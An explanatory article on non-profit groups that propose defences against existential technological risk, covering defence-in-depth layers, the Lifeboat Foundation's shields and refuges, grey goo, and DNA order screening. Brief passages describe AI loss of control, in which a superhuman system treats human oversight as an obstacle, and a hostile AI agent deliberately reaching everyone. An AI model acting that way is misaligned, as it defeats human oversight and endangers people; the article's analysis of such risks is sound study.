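# Non-state organisations that propose defences against existential technological risk, and how to assess them

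## Which organisations are these, and what counts as a defence?

Some organisations outside government try to prevent technology from causing a catastrophe that humanity could not recover from. Some are research centres inside universities. Others campaign, write technical standards, grade companies or give away money. Their proposals range from checking orders for custom-made DNA to banning superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every cognitive field. All are non-profit, and none can pass laws or sign treaties, so they have to work through others, such as legislators, laboratories, companies and voters.

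### Existential and global catastrophic risks

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The term took its current meaning from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2002 paper *Existential Risks* sorted dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and a thinning ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, involving events that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom excluded a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan for the same reason.

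A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm across the world, whether or not that harm is existential. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the field by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), points out that the term has no single precise definition.

Organisations don't all use "existential" in Bostrom's sense either. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, from a think tank called the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), quotes the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge defining such a risk as "one that threatens the existence of our entire species", which covers only extinction. Bostrom's definition is broader, and some of what it covers is contentious. In 2002 he counted it as an existential disaster if human life went on but humanity never developed into something "posthuman". A reader who sees no loss there can still agree with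 him about extinction. It helps to check which meaning each group uses before comparing their claims.

The usual argument for separating extinction from other enormous disasters comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy reproduces it in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014). Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the 99% war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the second difference was very much greater, because the surviving 1% could rebuild, and civilisation might then have most of a billion years ahead of it. Some philosophers reply that nobody is harmed when future people never come to exist, and some economists object that giving the future so much weight would demand unacceptable sacrifices today. Open Philanthropy's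 case for acting doesn't rest entirely on Parfit's argument. Governments and companies have weak incentives to deal with unlikely disasters that would harm everyone, so there is a role for philanthropy even on a horizon of decades.

Bostrom also defines risk subjectively, relative to what people know at the time, so a warning can be reasonable even if the danger turns out not to exist. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but nobody yet knew enough to be sure, so by his definition the test carried an existential risk.

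### The technologies

Nuclear weapons are the oldest worry. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins put the world's arsenals at about 12,500 warheads, down from a peak of over 70,000 in the 1980s. The fear is that soot from burning cities would cause a global catastrophe by rising into the upper atmosphere and dimming sunlight for years, so that crops fail. One modelling team estimates that a war between Russia and the United States would kill over 5 billion people, while another predicts much less soot and a milder outcome. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think such a war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but it would badly damage humanity's ability to deal with anything else.

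They know of no credible account of a natural pandemic killing everyone. Engineered pathogens worry people more, because a designer could combine traits such as a long symptom-free incubation and a high death rate, and because the necessary skill and equipment keep getting cheaper. The designer doesn't have to intend harm. Bostrom cites Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and accidentally made a mousepox strain that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones.

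The literature describes several ways AI could lead to existential catastrophe. People might use it to fight more destructive wars, or it might advance other dangerous sciences faster than anyone can govern them. The route most directly tied to extinction is loss of control, in which a system with superhuman planning ability pursues goals that differ from human ones and treats human oversight as an obstacle.

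Molecular machines are hypothetical robots the size of bacteria that could copy themselves using ordinary organic matter. In 2002 Bostrom put their deliberate misuse at the top of his rough ranking of ways humanity could go extinct, above nuclear war and badly programmed superintelligence. He reasoned that a destructive version would be easier to build than a defence against it, and that regulators would have no rare isotopes or big factories to look for. Nobody has built such a machine, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins give the subject a single sentence in their section on future technologies. Older organisations' programmes still reflect Bostrom's ranking.

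### What the organisations do

It is easier to sort activities than organisations, since many groups do several things at once.

Research centres, of which the Cambridge centre is a current example, study the risks and possible remedies. Such research can inform the work of other organisations. For example, the United Nations disaster-risk office and the International Science Council commissioned an introductory review, *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), to inform their own briefing note. Campaigners try to change what the public wants and what politicians do. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement whose signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it.

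Standard-setters write rules that laboratories and companies can adopt without waiting for a law. For example, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) in Geneva works on common standards for synthesis screening, which means checking DNA orders and the customers placing them for signs of danger. Scorers and auditors publish assessments of how safe a company, a country or the whole world is. The best-known example is the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists sets closer to or further from midnight. Funders, such as Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), pay for the other organisations' work.

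The Future of Life Institute campaigns, makes research grants and grades AI companies. These activities can go wrong in different ways, which a single verdict on the institute would obscure. A researcher can get a fact wrong, but it is worse when a campaign succeeds because of a mistaken fact.

### From 1945 to the present

Veterans of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, founded the Bulletin in 1945. Ten years later, Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto warning that nuclear war might end the human species. It led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists met to discuss how to reduce the danger of war. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) accordingly covers about seventy-five years. *Ripples on the great sea of life* (Beard and Torres, 2020) traces the worry back to the nineteenth century, but dates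 the academic field only to the past two decades and divides it into three waves. The first grew out of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. The second drew on longtermism, an ethical outlook that gives great weight to the far future and has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do most good. The third brought in researchers from disaster studies and neighbouring fields.

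The institutions followed Bostrom's paper. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The Cambridge centre opened in 2012. Its founders included the Astronomer Royal, Martin Rees, and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who also helped start the Future of Life Institute in March 2014. The field was still small in February 2014, when Open Philanthropy listed seven groups working on global catastrophic risks in general, including the Lifeboat Foundation, which relied heavily on volunteers. It put their combined budgets at a few million dollars a year. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024, after what the institute described as growing administrative headwinds in the philosophy faculty.

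### Prevention, response and resilience

All these groups offer some kind of defence. The most useful classification of defences is in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by the Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020). Most harmful events come nowhere near killing everyone, and the paper divides what stops them into three layers. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to start. Response makes a catastrophe that has started less likely to become global. Resilience makes a global catastrophe less likely to kill everyone or leave survivors who can never recover.

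If a terrorist group wanted to release an engineered virus, a DNA supplier refusing its order would be prevention. Doctors spotting the outbreak in its first week and health agencies containing it would be response. Isolated communities with their own food would provide resilience. The categories overlap in places (response plans have to exist before the outbreak, for example), but most measures help mainly at one stage.

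The paper also classifies dangers by how they get through each layer. Four of its five examples involve the technologies above (the fifth is an asteroid strike):

| Danger | Why prevention fails | Why response fails | Why resilience fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terrorists release an engineered virus | Someone intends the harm | The damage spreads by itself, step after step | People carry the virus wherever people live |
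| A false alarm starts a nuclear war | A known hazard slips past its safeguards | A few people can set off vast destruction in one step | Nuclear winter stops food from growing |
| A conventional proxy war escalates to nuclear war | Many people take part in doing deliberate harm | Nuclear weapons again multiply the damage in one step | Civilisation collapses and never recovers |
| Rapid learning produces a hostile AI agent | The developers do not foresee it | One improvement brings a huge jump in power | The agent deliberately tries to reach everyone |

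The classification is useful because it shows which remedies will be wasted on which risks. A self-sufficient shelter is a decent defence against a virus but a poor one against an adversary that can anticipate where survivors will hide. The AI row is out of date. In 2020 Cotton-Barratt and colleagues called that danger "unseen", arguing that nobody knew of an algorithm that would behave that way. In 2023 many leading technologists signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. The paper's scheme classes a danger that people foresee but do not intend as an accident, and accidents call for failsafes and safety rules more than for horizon scanning.

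Experts disagree most about resilience. The paper cites Karim Jebari, who proposed permanently staffed underground refuges, and Nick Beckstead, who argued that these would add little to the protection that submarine crews, remote peoples and existing shelters already provide. *No Place to Hide?*, a later study of where people would best survive a disaster, found that no place on Earth is resilient to every kind of global catastrophe. Australia did well across the widest range of scenarios, but even it would need continued trade and cooperation with other countries.

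Some defences also protect against more than one danger. A regional war that never escalates can still ruin the cooperation that pandemic control or arms treaties depend on, so keeping the peace strengthens several defences at once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such background conditions risk factors, and they leave open whether it is better to work on these or on specific dangers. If work on risk factors counts as a defence, almost any good policy can be described as a defence against extinction. An organisation that claims to provide such a defence should be able to say which layer it strengthens, and how.

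### How the layers multiply, and when the product misleads

Write *c* for the probability that a given danger causes a catastrophe in some period, *g* for the probability that the catastrophe becomes global once it has begun, and *e* for the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. The probability of extinction from that danger is then

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each factor is 10%. Then *p* is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, and cutting any one factor to 5% halves it to one in two thousand. The effect depends on the proportion by which a factor falls, so the same cut in percentage points does more when the factor is small. If the factors are 10%, 90% and 10%, *p* is 0.9%. Taking five percentage points off *c* halves *p* to 0.45%, while taking five points off *g* lowers it only to 0.85%. With a large asteroid, for example, there is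 almost no stage at which to contain the damage once it has hit, so money does more good in deflection or food supplies.

The paper recommends funding all three layers when each has a fair chance of working, because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out. This applies to a large total budget, but a small organisation can sensibly spend all its money on one layer.

The formula is exact only because *g* and *e* are conditional probabilities. For example, *g* is the chance that response fails *given that prevention has already failed*. If the layers tend to fail together, estimating each layer's chance of failure separately and multiplying the results can give a badly wrong answer.

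Suppose nine decades in ten are calm, and in a calm decade each layer has a 5% chance of failing when tested. The tenth decade is strained, perhaps by a war between great powers, and each layer then has a 55% chance of failing. Averaged over all decades, every layer fails 10% of the time, just as before, and someone who multiplies the averages will again get one in a thousand. Doing it properly:

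- calm decades contribute 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, about 0.0001
- strained decades contribute 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55, about 0.0166

The total is about 0.0168, or one in sixty, which is nearly seventeen times the naive product. Almost all of the risk comes from the strained decades. The naive product is too small because a catastrophe, if one starts, has probably started in a strained decade, when the other layers are weak too. In this example, if prevention fails, response has a 32.5% chance of failing, and if both fail, resilience has about a 52% chance of failing.

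Layers of defence are not always independent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two aircraft collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to this one, and the congestion ruled out the usual precaution of separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Layers can also interfere with each other: travel restrictions that slow a pandemic may also slow the research that would make the disease survivable. The paper mentions such interactions but leaves them out of its advice on budgets, so "fund all three" is a starting point. A group that counts its layers as independent safeguards is probably overstating its protection.

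### Theory of change and counterfactual impact

Very few organisations lower *c*, *g* or *e* directly. Most do something else, such as publishing a report, that they expect to lead to a lower probability. A theory of change is the chain of steps by which an organisation expects its work to reduce a risk. For example, a town that gives away bicycle helmets expects parents to collect them, children to wear them, and fewer of the children who fall off to get head injuries. If the helmets stay in the cupboard, the chain breaks at the second step, however many the town gave away. A petition against superintelligence needs a longer chain, in which people sign, legislators take notice, a law passes, companies obey it, and developers in other countries don't carry on anyway. The number of signatures is evidence about the first step only.

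Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the organisation. If a government adopted a screening rule after a group lobbied for it, but would have adopted the same rule a year later anyway, the group's impact is one extra year of screening rather than all the screening that followed.

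## What did the early groups propose, and what came of it?

Eric Klien, an online-dating entrepreneur, founded the Lifeboat Foundation in Nevada in 2002. The foundation has proposed defences against a wide range of risks. According to KurzweilAI's *Lifeboat Foundation announces new existential-risk programs* (2006), it launched four programmes in August 2006 and announced eleven more, including one against antimatter. By January 2026 it listed twelve current programmes.

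The Lifeboat Foundation divides its programmes into "shields", meant to prevent existential events, and "preservers", meant to help civilisation survive them. The programmes' names don't reliably follow this division. SecurityPreserver is preventive, since it would use surveillance to catch attackers before they strike, while LifeShield Bunkers is meant to provide resilience. LifePreserver offers advice on slowing one's own ageing, which doesn't clearly strengthen any layer of defence.

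### Grey goo and the active shield

Lifeboat's nanotechnology programme is partly a response to the self-copying molecular machines that Bostrom ranked high. The engineer Eric Drexler imagined them in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about building almost anything atom by atom. If one escaped, it might turn the living world into more machines. This is the "grey goo" scenario, and writers on the subject call the machines ecophages.

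The danger comes from repeated doubling. Suppose one machine weighs a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, and all life on Earth weighs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms. The machine's descendants need about 60 doublings to reach one tonne, and only 40 more to equal the weight of all life. If defenders first notice the machines when there is a tonne of them, they have 40 doubling times left. Drexler's own illustration used a doubling time of 1,000 seconds. The slower speeds here are for comparison:

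| Doubling time | Time left after the first tonne | Growth during a six-hour delay | Extra warning from noticing the first gram |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 seconds | 11 hours | 3 million times | 5½ hours |
| 1 hour | 40 hours | 64 times | 20 hours |
| 1 day | 40 days | 1.2 times | 20 days |

At one doubling per day, the defenders could debate for a week and still have a month left. At Drexler's speed, they would have almost no time to confer. A detector that notices a gram instead of a tonne must be a million times as sensitive, but it gives them only 20 more doublings of warning.

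Drexler proposed an "active shield" of defensive machines, deployed in advance, that would automatically attack dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells attack bacteria. The Lifeboat Foundation's *FAQ* describes its version, NanoShield, as an "immune system" of sensors and responders. The *FAQ* claims that NanoShield improves on Drexler's shield by including non-specific defences as well as defences against particular threats. It also says that the shield's owners could use it to oppress people, and that a software bug or a hacker could turn it against what it was meant to protect.

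The table assumes that the machines never run short of material, get in each other's way or overheat. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas explains that taking living matter apart and rebuilding it as machinery would use about 100 megajoules per kilogram with foreseeable designs, and that this energy ends up as heat. Machines that worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, which he put near the threshold for immediate detection by climatologists, would need about 20 months to finish. To finish in two months, they would have to give off heat ten times as fast.

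So an ecophage can't be both quick and inconspicuous, but that alone doesn't make anyone safe. If the machines keep doubling at a steady rate, they release half their heat during the last doubling, so a rise in the planet's average temperature could come too late to be much use as a warning. Someone would have to look for small hot patches early on. Freitas names "our determination and readiness to stop them" as the most important limit.

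In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, raised a more basic objection. Their paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need free-living replicators. A small factory could hold its molecular tools in fixed positions and run on prepared chemicals. It could make the parts for another factory, but it couldn't spread and consume its surroundings, because nothing in it could move about or use natural materials. Building a machine that could would take great effort for little reward. Drexler and Phoenix still wanted a ban on such machines, but they thought new weapons and an arms race were the larger worry.

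If they are right, accidental grey goo is very unlikely, and the main remaining risk is that someone makes it deliberately. Lifeboat's view moved in that direction too. An early version of its website called grey goo "inevitable". In a post on the site of the Foresight Institute, the nanotechnology group that Drexler co-founded, a reader complained about the alarmist tone (Foresight Institute's *Lifeboat Foundation overstating nanotech dangers*). In its later FAQ, Lifeboat accepts that safe manufacturing systems would be fairly easy to design and worries instead about a hobbyist who destroys the world for no reason, as people write pointless computer viruses. That worry would be reasonable if the technology existed. Lifeboat also suggested in the FAQ that molecular manufacturing might arrive by 2020, but it did not.

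### Build defences, or give the technology up?

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired*. He argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics are in one respect more dangerous than nuclear weapons, because their products may be able to copy themselves and making them may require knowledge but no rare materials or large factories. He didn't trust active shields, which he thought might attack the biosphere the way an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He proposed relinquishment, meaning that people should stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge, and cited the American decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent.

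The inventor Ray Kurzweil disagreed. He thought a broad ban would deprive people of enormous benefits and drive the work underground, where defenders would learn less about it. He wanted far more money for specific defensive technologies. The nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle argued more strongly against bans. In an interview that the Foresight Institute quoted, he said that a relinquishment that is 99.99% effective only ensures that the remaining 0.01% develop the technology.

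Merkle's argument is too broad because it would also apply to bans on biological weapons, which are not 100% effective either. Such a ban can still reduce the number of people working on a weapon and slow down those who continue, which gives defenders time. How much time depends on whether a small group could finish the weapon alone. That possibility also poses some difficulty for Joy's position, because weapons that need no large factories would, as Bostrom noted, leave regulators little to look for. Merkle and Joy disagree mostly about whether anyone could enforce a ban and whether defence can keep up with attack, and the answers to both questions vary by technology.

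In practice, Kurzweil and Joy were closer than this suggests. Kurzweil supported narrow bans on specific dangerous information, and in 2005 he and Joy wrote an article in the *New York Times* objecting to the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome. Lifeboat took the same middle position. It said slowing dangerous technologies is usually not feasible, so it would try to speed up defences, but it also opposed putting the 1918 genome on the internet.

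The Foresight Institute tried to make the technology safer by design. In guidelines first published in 2000, it told developers not to build replicators that could copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. It suggested making any replicator depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that doesn't occur in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside, so that an escaped machine would stop. Such rules bind only people who choose to follow them, but if Drexler and Phoenix are right that no manufacturer needs a free-living replicator, honest developers give up almost nothing by doing so.

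ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, focused on products much closer to market. Governments were already spending heavily on nanotechnology. The Pari Center's *Nanotechnology And Mass Destruction* reports that the United States Congress provided $604.4 million for the national programme in the 2002 financial year. Most of this research concerned materials and electronics rather than replicators. In *The Big Down* (2003), ETC Group called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials until somebody had assessed their effects on health, the environment and society. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering decided that the evidence didn't justify a moratorium, but they recommended avoiding the release of manufactured nanoparticles until more was known. ETC Group's proposal had an advantage over NanoShield because it dealt with particles that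 existed and that toxicologists could test.

### Shields against pathogens and AI

Many measures in Lifeboat's BioShield (not the American government's Project BioShield) don't depend on future inventions. In *BioShield*, Maurer and other Lifeboat advisers ask every DNA supplier to screen its orders and the government to endorse better lists of dangerous sequences. They explain that existing lists produce so many false alarms that a supplier filling a thousand small orders a day can't check them all by hand. They also want a confidential hotline for anyone planning a risky experiment. To prepare for an outbreak, they want governments to stockpile two reusable industrial respirators for every citizen, because each can replace hundreds of disposable masks.

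This list is mostly sensible, but Lifeboat's other main demand was for a $100 billion effort to speed up antiviral technology, which only a government could pay for. The current text also doesn't show that Lifeboat thought of these measures first, because it discusses the 2020 coronavirus pandemic and so has changed since the programme began.

AIShield is much weaker. In *AIShield*, Bach, Berleant and Potapov start from the slogan that the best defence against unfriendly AI is Friendly AI, meaning a generally capable AI whose effect on humanity is positive. They back the proposal of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), which originally meant to build such a system itself, according to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field. One of AIShield's own examples illustrates the core problem: a system told to eradicate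 malaria might do it by eradicating mammals.

Elsewhere in the text, Lifeboat's advisers call harm from badly specified goals the most important risk, but in another passage they say the main focus should be on people who deliberately give an AI malevolent goals. They also recommend giving AI systems equal rights, in the hope that the systems will do the same for humans, but they give no reason to expect a system to reason this way. They concede that solutions "so far have not been found". It is misleading to call this text a shield, though a statement of a problem can be worth publishing.

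### Bunkers, space colonies and an archive on the Moon

Lifeboat's bunker programme is meant to keep some people alive in sealed refuges if BioShield and NanoShield fail. Van Nedervelde, Wang and Wells, who describe the programme, say a large bunker could resemble Biosphere 2, a sealed greenhouse complex in Arizona. They also suggest ordinary improvements such as better nails in houses and stronger hospitals. They claim that a 10- to 50-fold reduction in deaths is "very doable" but give no calculation to support it. For the bunkers themselves, they invite readers to volunteer and promise to get in touch if enough people in the same area do so.

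Biosphere 2 is a discouraging model for a refuge. It cost $200 million, according to The Space Review, and during its first two-year mission the oxygen fell so low that the managers had to pump more in. Slate Star Codex's *[ACC] Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?* (2019) lists other partial precedents, including Antarctic bases, nuclear submarines and the International Space Station. All of these rely on outside supplies, which a refuge would have to do without after a global catastrophe.

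Lifeboat's most ambitious refuge is Ark I, a space station with 1,000 residents and room for 500 visitors. In *Ark I*, Dickey, Doehring and Globus give it four wheels with a radius of 150 metres, each turning about 2.44 times a minute so that people at the rim feel their normal weight. Their calculation is correct, since an object moving in a circle of radius *r* at angular speed *ω* accelerates at *ω*²*r*. At 2.44 turns a minute, *ω* is about 0.256 radians a second, so the acceleration at the rim is 0.256² × 150, or about 9.8 metres per second squared, the same as gravity on Earth.

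Getting the materials into space is much harder. One way to keep out radiation is to cover the hull with ten tonnes of rock or soil per square metre. Shielding 42 square metres, the floor area of a small flat, would take about as much mass as the whole International Space Station. The designers would therefore get bulk materials from the Moon or asteroids, which requires mining and transport systems that nobody has built. In *Space Habitats*, Doehring rates five ways of reaching space without conventional rockets on NASA's nine-step scale of technical readiness, and none scores above six. He also says that a habitat will be truly self-sufficient only when people can make its most complicated parts, such as nuclear reactors, away from Earth. Until then, a colony that outlived the Earth might die when a part wore out. In January 2026, Lifeboat still reported only that it had "begun design".

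A bunker on Earth would be much cheaper than a space colony, but the FAQ rejects islands and deep-sea colonies because they would still be inside the biosphere, where grey goo could reach them. The case for space therefore depends heavily on the danger that Drexler and Phoenix had done most to discount. A second argument is that if every person has the same small chance of destroying their whole community, a colony of 1,000 people is six million times safer than a planet of six billion. But the chance isn't the same in both places, because a saboteur can kill everyone on a space station by letting the air out, which is impossible on a planet.

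The Alliance to Rescue Civilization wanted to save knowledge as well as people. It proposed a staffed base on the Moon that would hold a full record of civilisation and help survivors rebuild. The journalist William Burrows and the biochemist Robert Shapiro set out the idea in a 1999 essay, according to the NZ Herald, and Burrows (2001) presented it to a conference of space engineers in *An Alliance to Rescue Civilization*. Shapiro wrote on the website Edge that scientists now keep records such as genomes in computers because they are far too long for books. Bernard Foing, a European Space Agency scientist, later suggested a similar store of DNA, which Burrows welcomed in *Noah's Cosmic Ark*.

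Lifeboat absorbed the Alliance in 2007, although the scholarly paper *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity's Data on the Moon* says that Shapiro and his colleagues organised the Alliance until 2009. Neither group put anything on the Moon. The Arch Mission Foundation, a separate organisation, says that it sent a 30-million-page archive there in 2019 and believes the archive survived the lander's crash. The foundation had scaled the idea down to fit on somebody else's spacecraft. Its archive has no staff, so it helps only if survivors can get to it or later visitors find it.

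### Lifeboat's record

Lifeboat had far less money than its plans required. The journalist Ashlee Vance reported in *Bloomberg Businessweek* in December 2011 that it had raised just over $500,000 and had spent most of it on conferences and publishing papers. The BioShield proposal alone would have cost 200,000 times as much. Vance also found it unclear how far along any of the projects were. A year earlier the writer Sonia Arrison, who sat on one of Lifeboat's advisory boards, had told him that the group was "basically a Website, that raises money for various things". Lifeboat's staff did know that money was short. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Risks Not Worth Worrying About* (2007) argued that with a finite budget and few working hours it should concentrate on the areas where it could do most good. Yet its list of programmes kept growing, which is hard to reconcile with that advice.

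The list of advisers is the most impressive part of the website. The foundation had 221 advisers in October 2006, according to an old copy of Wikipedia's *Lifeboat Foundation*, and now has more than 3,000, including several Nobel laureates. Some advisers plainly did work, since they wrote the programme pages. But 3,000 people can't be closely supervising an organisation this small, and a famous name on the list shows only that the person agreed to appear there. A donor would learn more from a list of what each adviser had reviewed or changed.

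Klien's own account of his purpose is a more serious problem. In a 2007 guest post on the blog of the American political commentator Pamela Geller, he described faith in accelerating technology as a "Religion of Science" that no civilisation had survived. He said he had built Lifeboat around a "Trojan Horse meme", giving as an example the mission statement's opening promise to encourage scientific advancement. He hoped that presenting the group this way would raise enough money for "at least SOME people" to survive. This doesn't make the programmes a sham, since someone can want both refuges and better vaccines. But advisers and donors who took the mission statement at face value may have been supporting a different aim from the founder's, and few of them were likely to read the blog where he explained it.

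The same 2006 Wikipedia article stated that Lifeboat was tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3), the part of American tax law that covers charities. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the article doesn't establish this. Even if the entry was correct in 2006, it could be out of date, because the Internal Revenue Service automatically revokes the exemption of a group that fails to file for three years in a row. The label "non-profit" doesn't establish exemption either, since a group can be a non-profit corporation under state law without holding a federal exemption. A donor should look up the foundation's exact legal name in the agency's online register before counting on a tax deduction.

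Lifeboat can fairly claim a modest role in getting people to think about these risks when few organisations did, though it has no working shield or refuge. It helped to organise a day-long seminar on global catastrophic risks in California in November 2008, alongside the IEET and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (the Lifeboat Foundation lists the event). It also published books and compiled a long list of dangers.

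The Lifeboat Foundation's best idea may have been one of its cheapest, a proposed $30,000 theoretical study of whether an ecophage could work at all. The study was the first goal of the foundation's NanoShield fund. When the fund started, the foundation's spokesman admitted that it wouldn't be paying for orbiting lasers any time soon (Lifeboat Foundation's *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008)). Freitas's *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of "Thermal Censorship"* explained that the chemical steps for building diamond atom by atom looked very reliable at about −193°C, but that at room temperature other reactions might compete with them and put atoms in the wrong place. A factory could refrigerate its workspace, but a microscopic ecophage would have to build its copies at the temperature of its surroundings. It would also have no room for error-checking or spare production lines, so enough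 mistakes would stop it from reproducing.

A clear result would have been useful either way. If the chemistry had failed at room temperature, diamond-based ecophages would be much easier to defend against, and Lifeboat could have scaled back NanoShield accordingly. If it had worked, Lifeboat would have had its strongest case yet for worrying.

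## What do they propose against engineered pandemics?

In BioShield, Lifeboat's advisers asked for every DNA supplier to screen its orders, a request that legislators in several countries are now considering. Other organisations that want this have since built screening software. Other proposals aim to detect outbreaks sooner, make shared air safer, and persuade biologists never to build a particular kind of bacterium.

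### From a DNA order to a decision

Researchers who need a stretch of DNA usually order it from a company that makes it. Someone who wanted to build a dangerous virus from its published genetic code would also have to get the DNA from somewhere, so the order is a natural place to stop them.

Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, describes how his DNA-synthesis company and others like it screen orders. Software compares each ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If nothing matches, the company makes the DNA. If something does, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order, because vaccine developers need viral sequences too.

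In 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, set up a working group on a shared screening tool, according to its *Common Mechanism to Prevent Illicit Gene Synthesis*. The resulting tool, the Common Mechanism, now belongs to IBBIS. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Wheeler, Carter and colleagues, 2024) presents it as a way to overcome several obstacles, including the cost of developing screening tools. SecureDNA, based in Basel, also works on screening.

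### How well screening works

The best regular test comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency. Since August 2025 it has supplied a monthly set of 1,000 sequences, which DNA suppliers can get through IBBIS, SecureDNA and the research organisation MITRE. Only 400 of the sequences count towards the score, 200 dangerous and 200 harmless. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* reports that, as of July 2026, median sensitivity (the share of dangerous sequences that a supplier flags) was 96.75% and median accuracy (the share of all graded answers that are right) was 97.88%. To pass, a supplier needs more than 95% sensitivity and more than 75% accuracy.

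These percentages are easier to judge as counts. The last column below assumes a supplier with 1,000 orders a day, nearly all of them harmless and about as hard to classify as the test sequences:

| Supplier | Dangerous sequences missed, of 200 | Harmless sequences flagged, of 200 | False alarms per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both scores at the median | 6 or 7 | 2 | 10 |
| Both scores just above the pass mark | 9 | 90 | 450 |

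A small team can handle ten enquiries a day. At 450, staff would probably start approving orders without checking them properly, which is the problem BioShield warns about. The pass mark allows few misses but a great many false alarms. That makes sense for a safety test, but a tool could pass it and still be close to useless in a busy company.

The monthly test is voluntary, and suppliers know that they are taking it. NIST has also placed twelve real orders with various suppliers for viral fragments it wanted as reference material for diagnostic tests. Suppliers followed up in some way on nine of the orders before sending anything. The other three went through without questions, but they weren't necessarily failures, since a supplier may have spotted the sequence and recognised NIST as a legitimate customer.

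Suppliers did much worse in a red-team study, in which testers play the attacker. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the testers placed orders in the name of an organisation that didn't exist. Most of the suppliers they tried shipped material that a careful check should have stopped, including nearly all the tested members of the industry's own screening body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Suppliers can still score well on NIST's monthly test because it measures whether they recognise a sequence they are given. The red-team study also tested whether they asked who was buying, so it is the better guide to whether screening would stop an attacker today.

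Software that compares orders with known threats can also miss altered versions of dangerous proteins designed with AI, as Microsoft researchers and several screening bodies reported in *Science* in 2025. The software's makers updated it, which closed most of the gap. In later tests, the updated screening tools still varied in performance, according to Zakaria and colleagues.

However, a sequence that gets past the software may not work. NIST, Microsoft and the DNA supplier Twist made AI-designed versions of harmless proteins, as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and tested how they functioned. The designs had the right predicted shape but didn't necessarily keep the original protein's function. So the number of sequences that evade screening overstates the danger, though nobody can tell by how much from harmless proteins alone.

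### Suppliers that don't screen

IBBIS's map of DNA suppliers around the world lists more than 700, of which only 69 have screening that can be identified from public information. The real share is probably higher than one in ten, because a company can screen without advertising it. The share of orders screened must be higher still, because the big suppliers commonly screen. But researchers IBBIS interviewed in 15 African countries reported little or no screening by their suppliers.

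Companies have a commercial reason not to screen, because checks cost money and delay orders. A supplier that skips them can be cheaper and faster than competitors whose screening protects everyone. Gammack has a point when he calls the present arrangement an honour system, although his company would gain from rules that bind its rivals.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets out what the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio would count as victory by 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic red-team tests. Legitimate customers should still get DNA cheaply and easily. Sentinel Bio also wants enough secrecy that a bad actor can't easily tell which suppliers would let an order through.

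Suppose 80% of suppliers screen orders, and 90% of those recognise a dangerous one. Then 72% of suppliers would stop it, and an attacker who picks a supplier at random has a 28% chance of success. If a refusal has no consequences and the attacker keeps trying, that chance rises to 63% within three attempts and 81% within five. If the first refusal brings the police, the chance stays at 28%. So what a supplier does after refusing an order matters about as much as how many suppliers screen.

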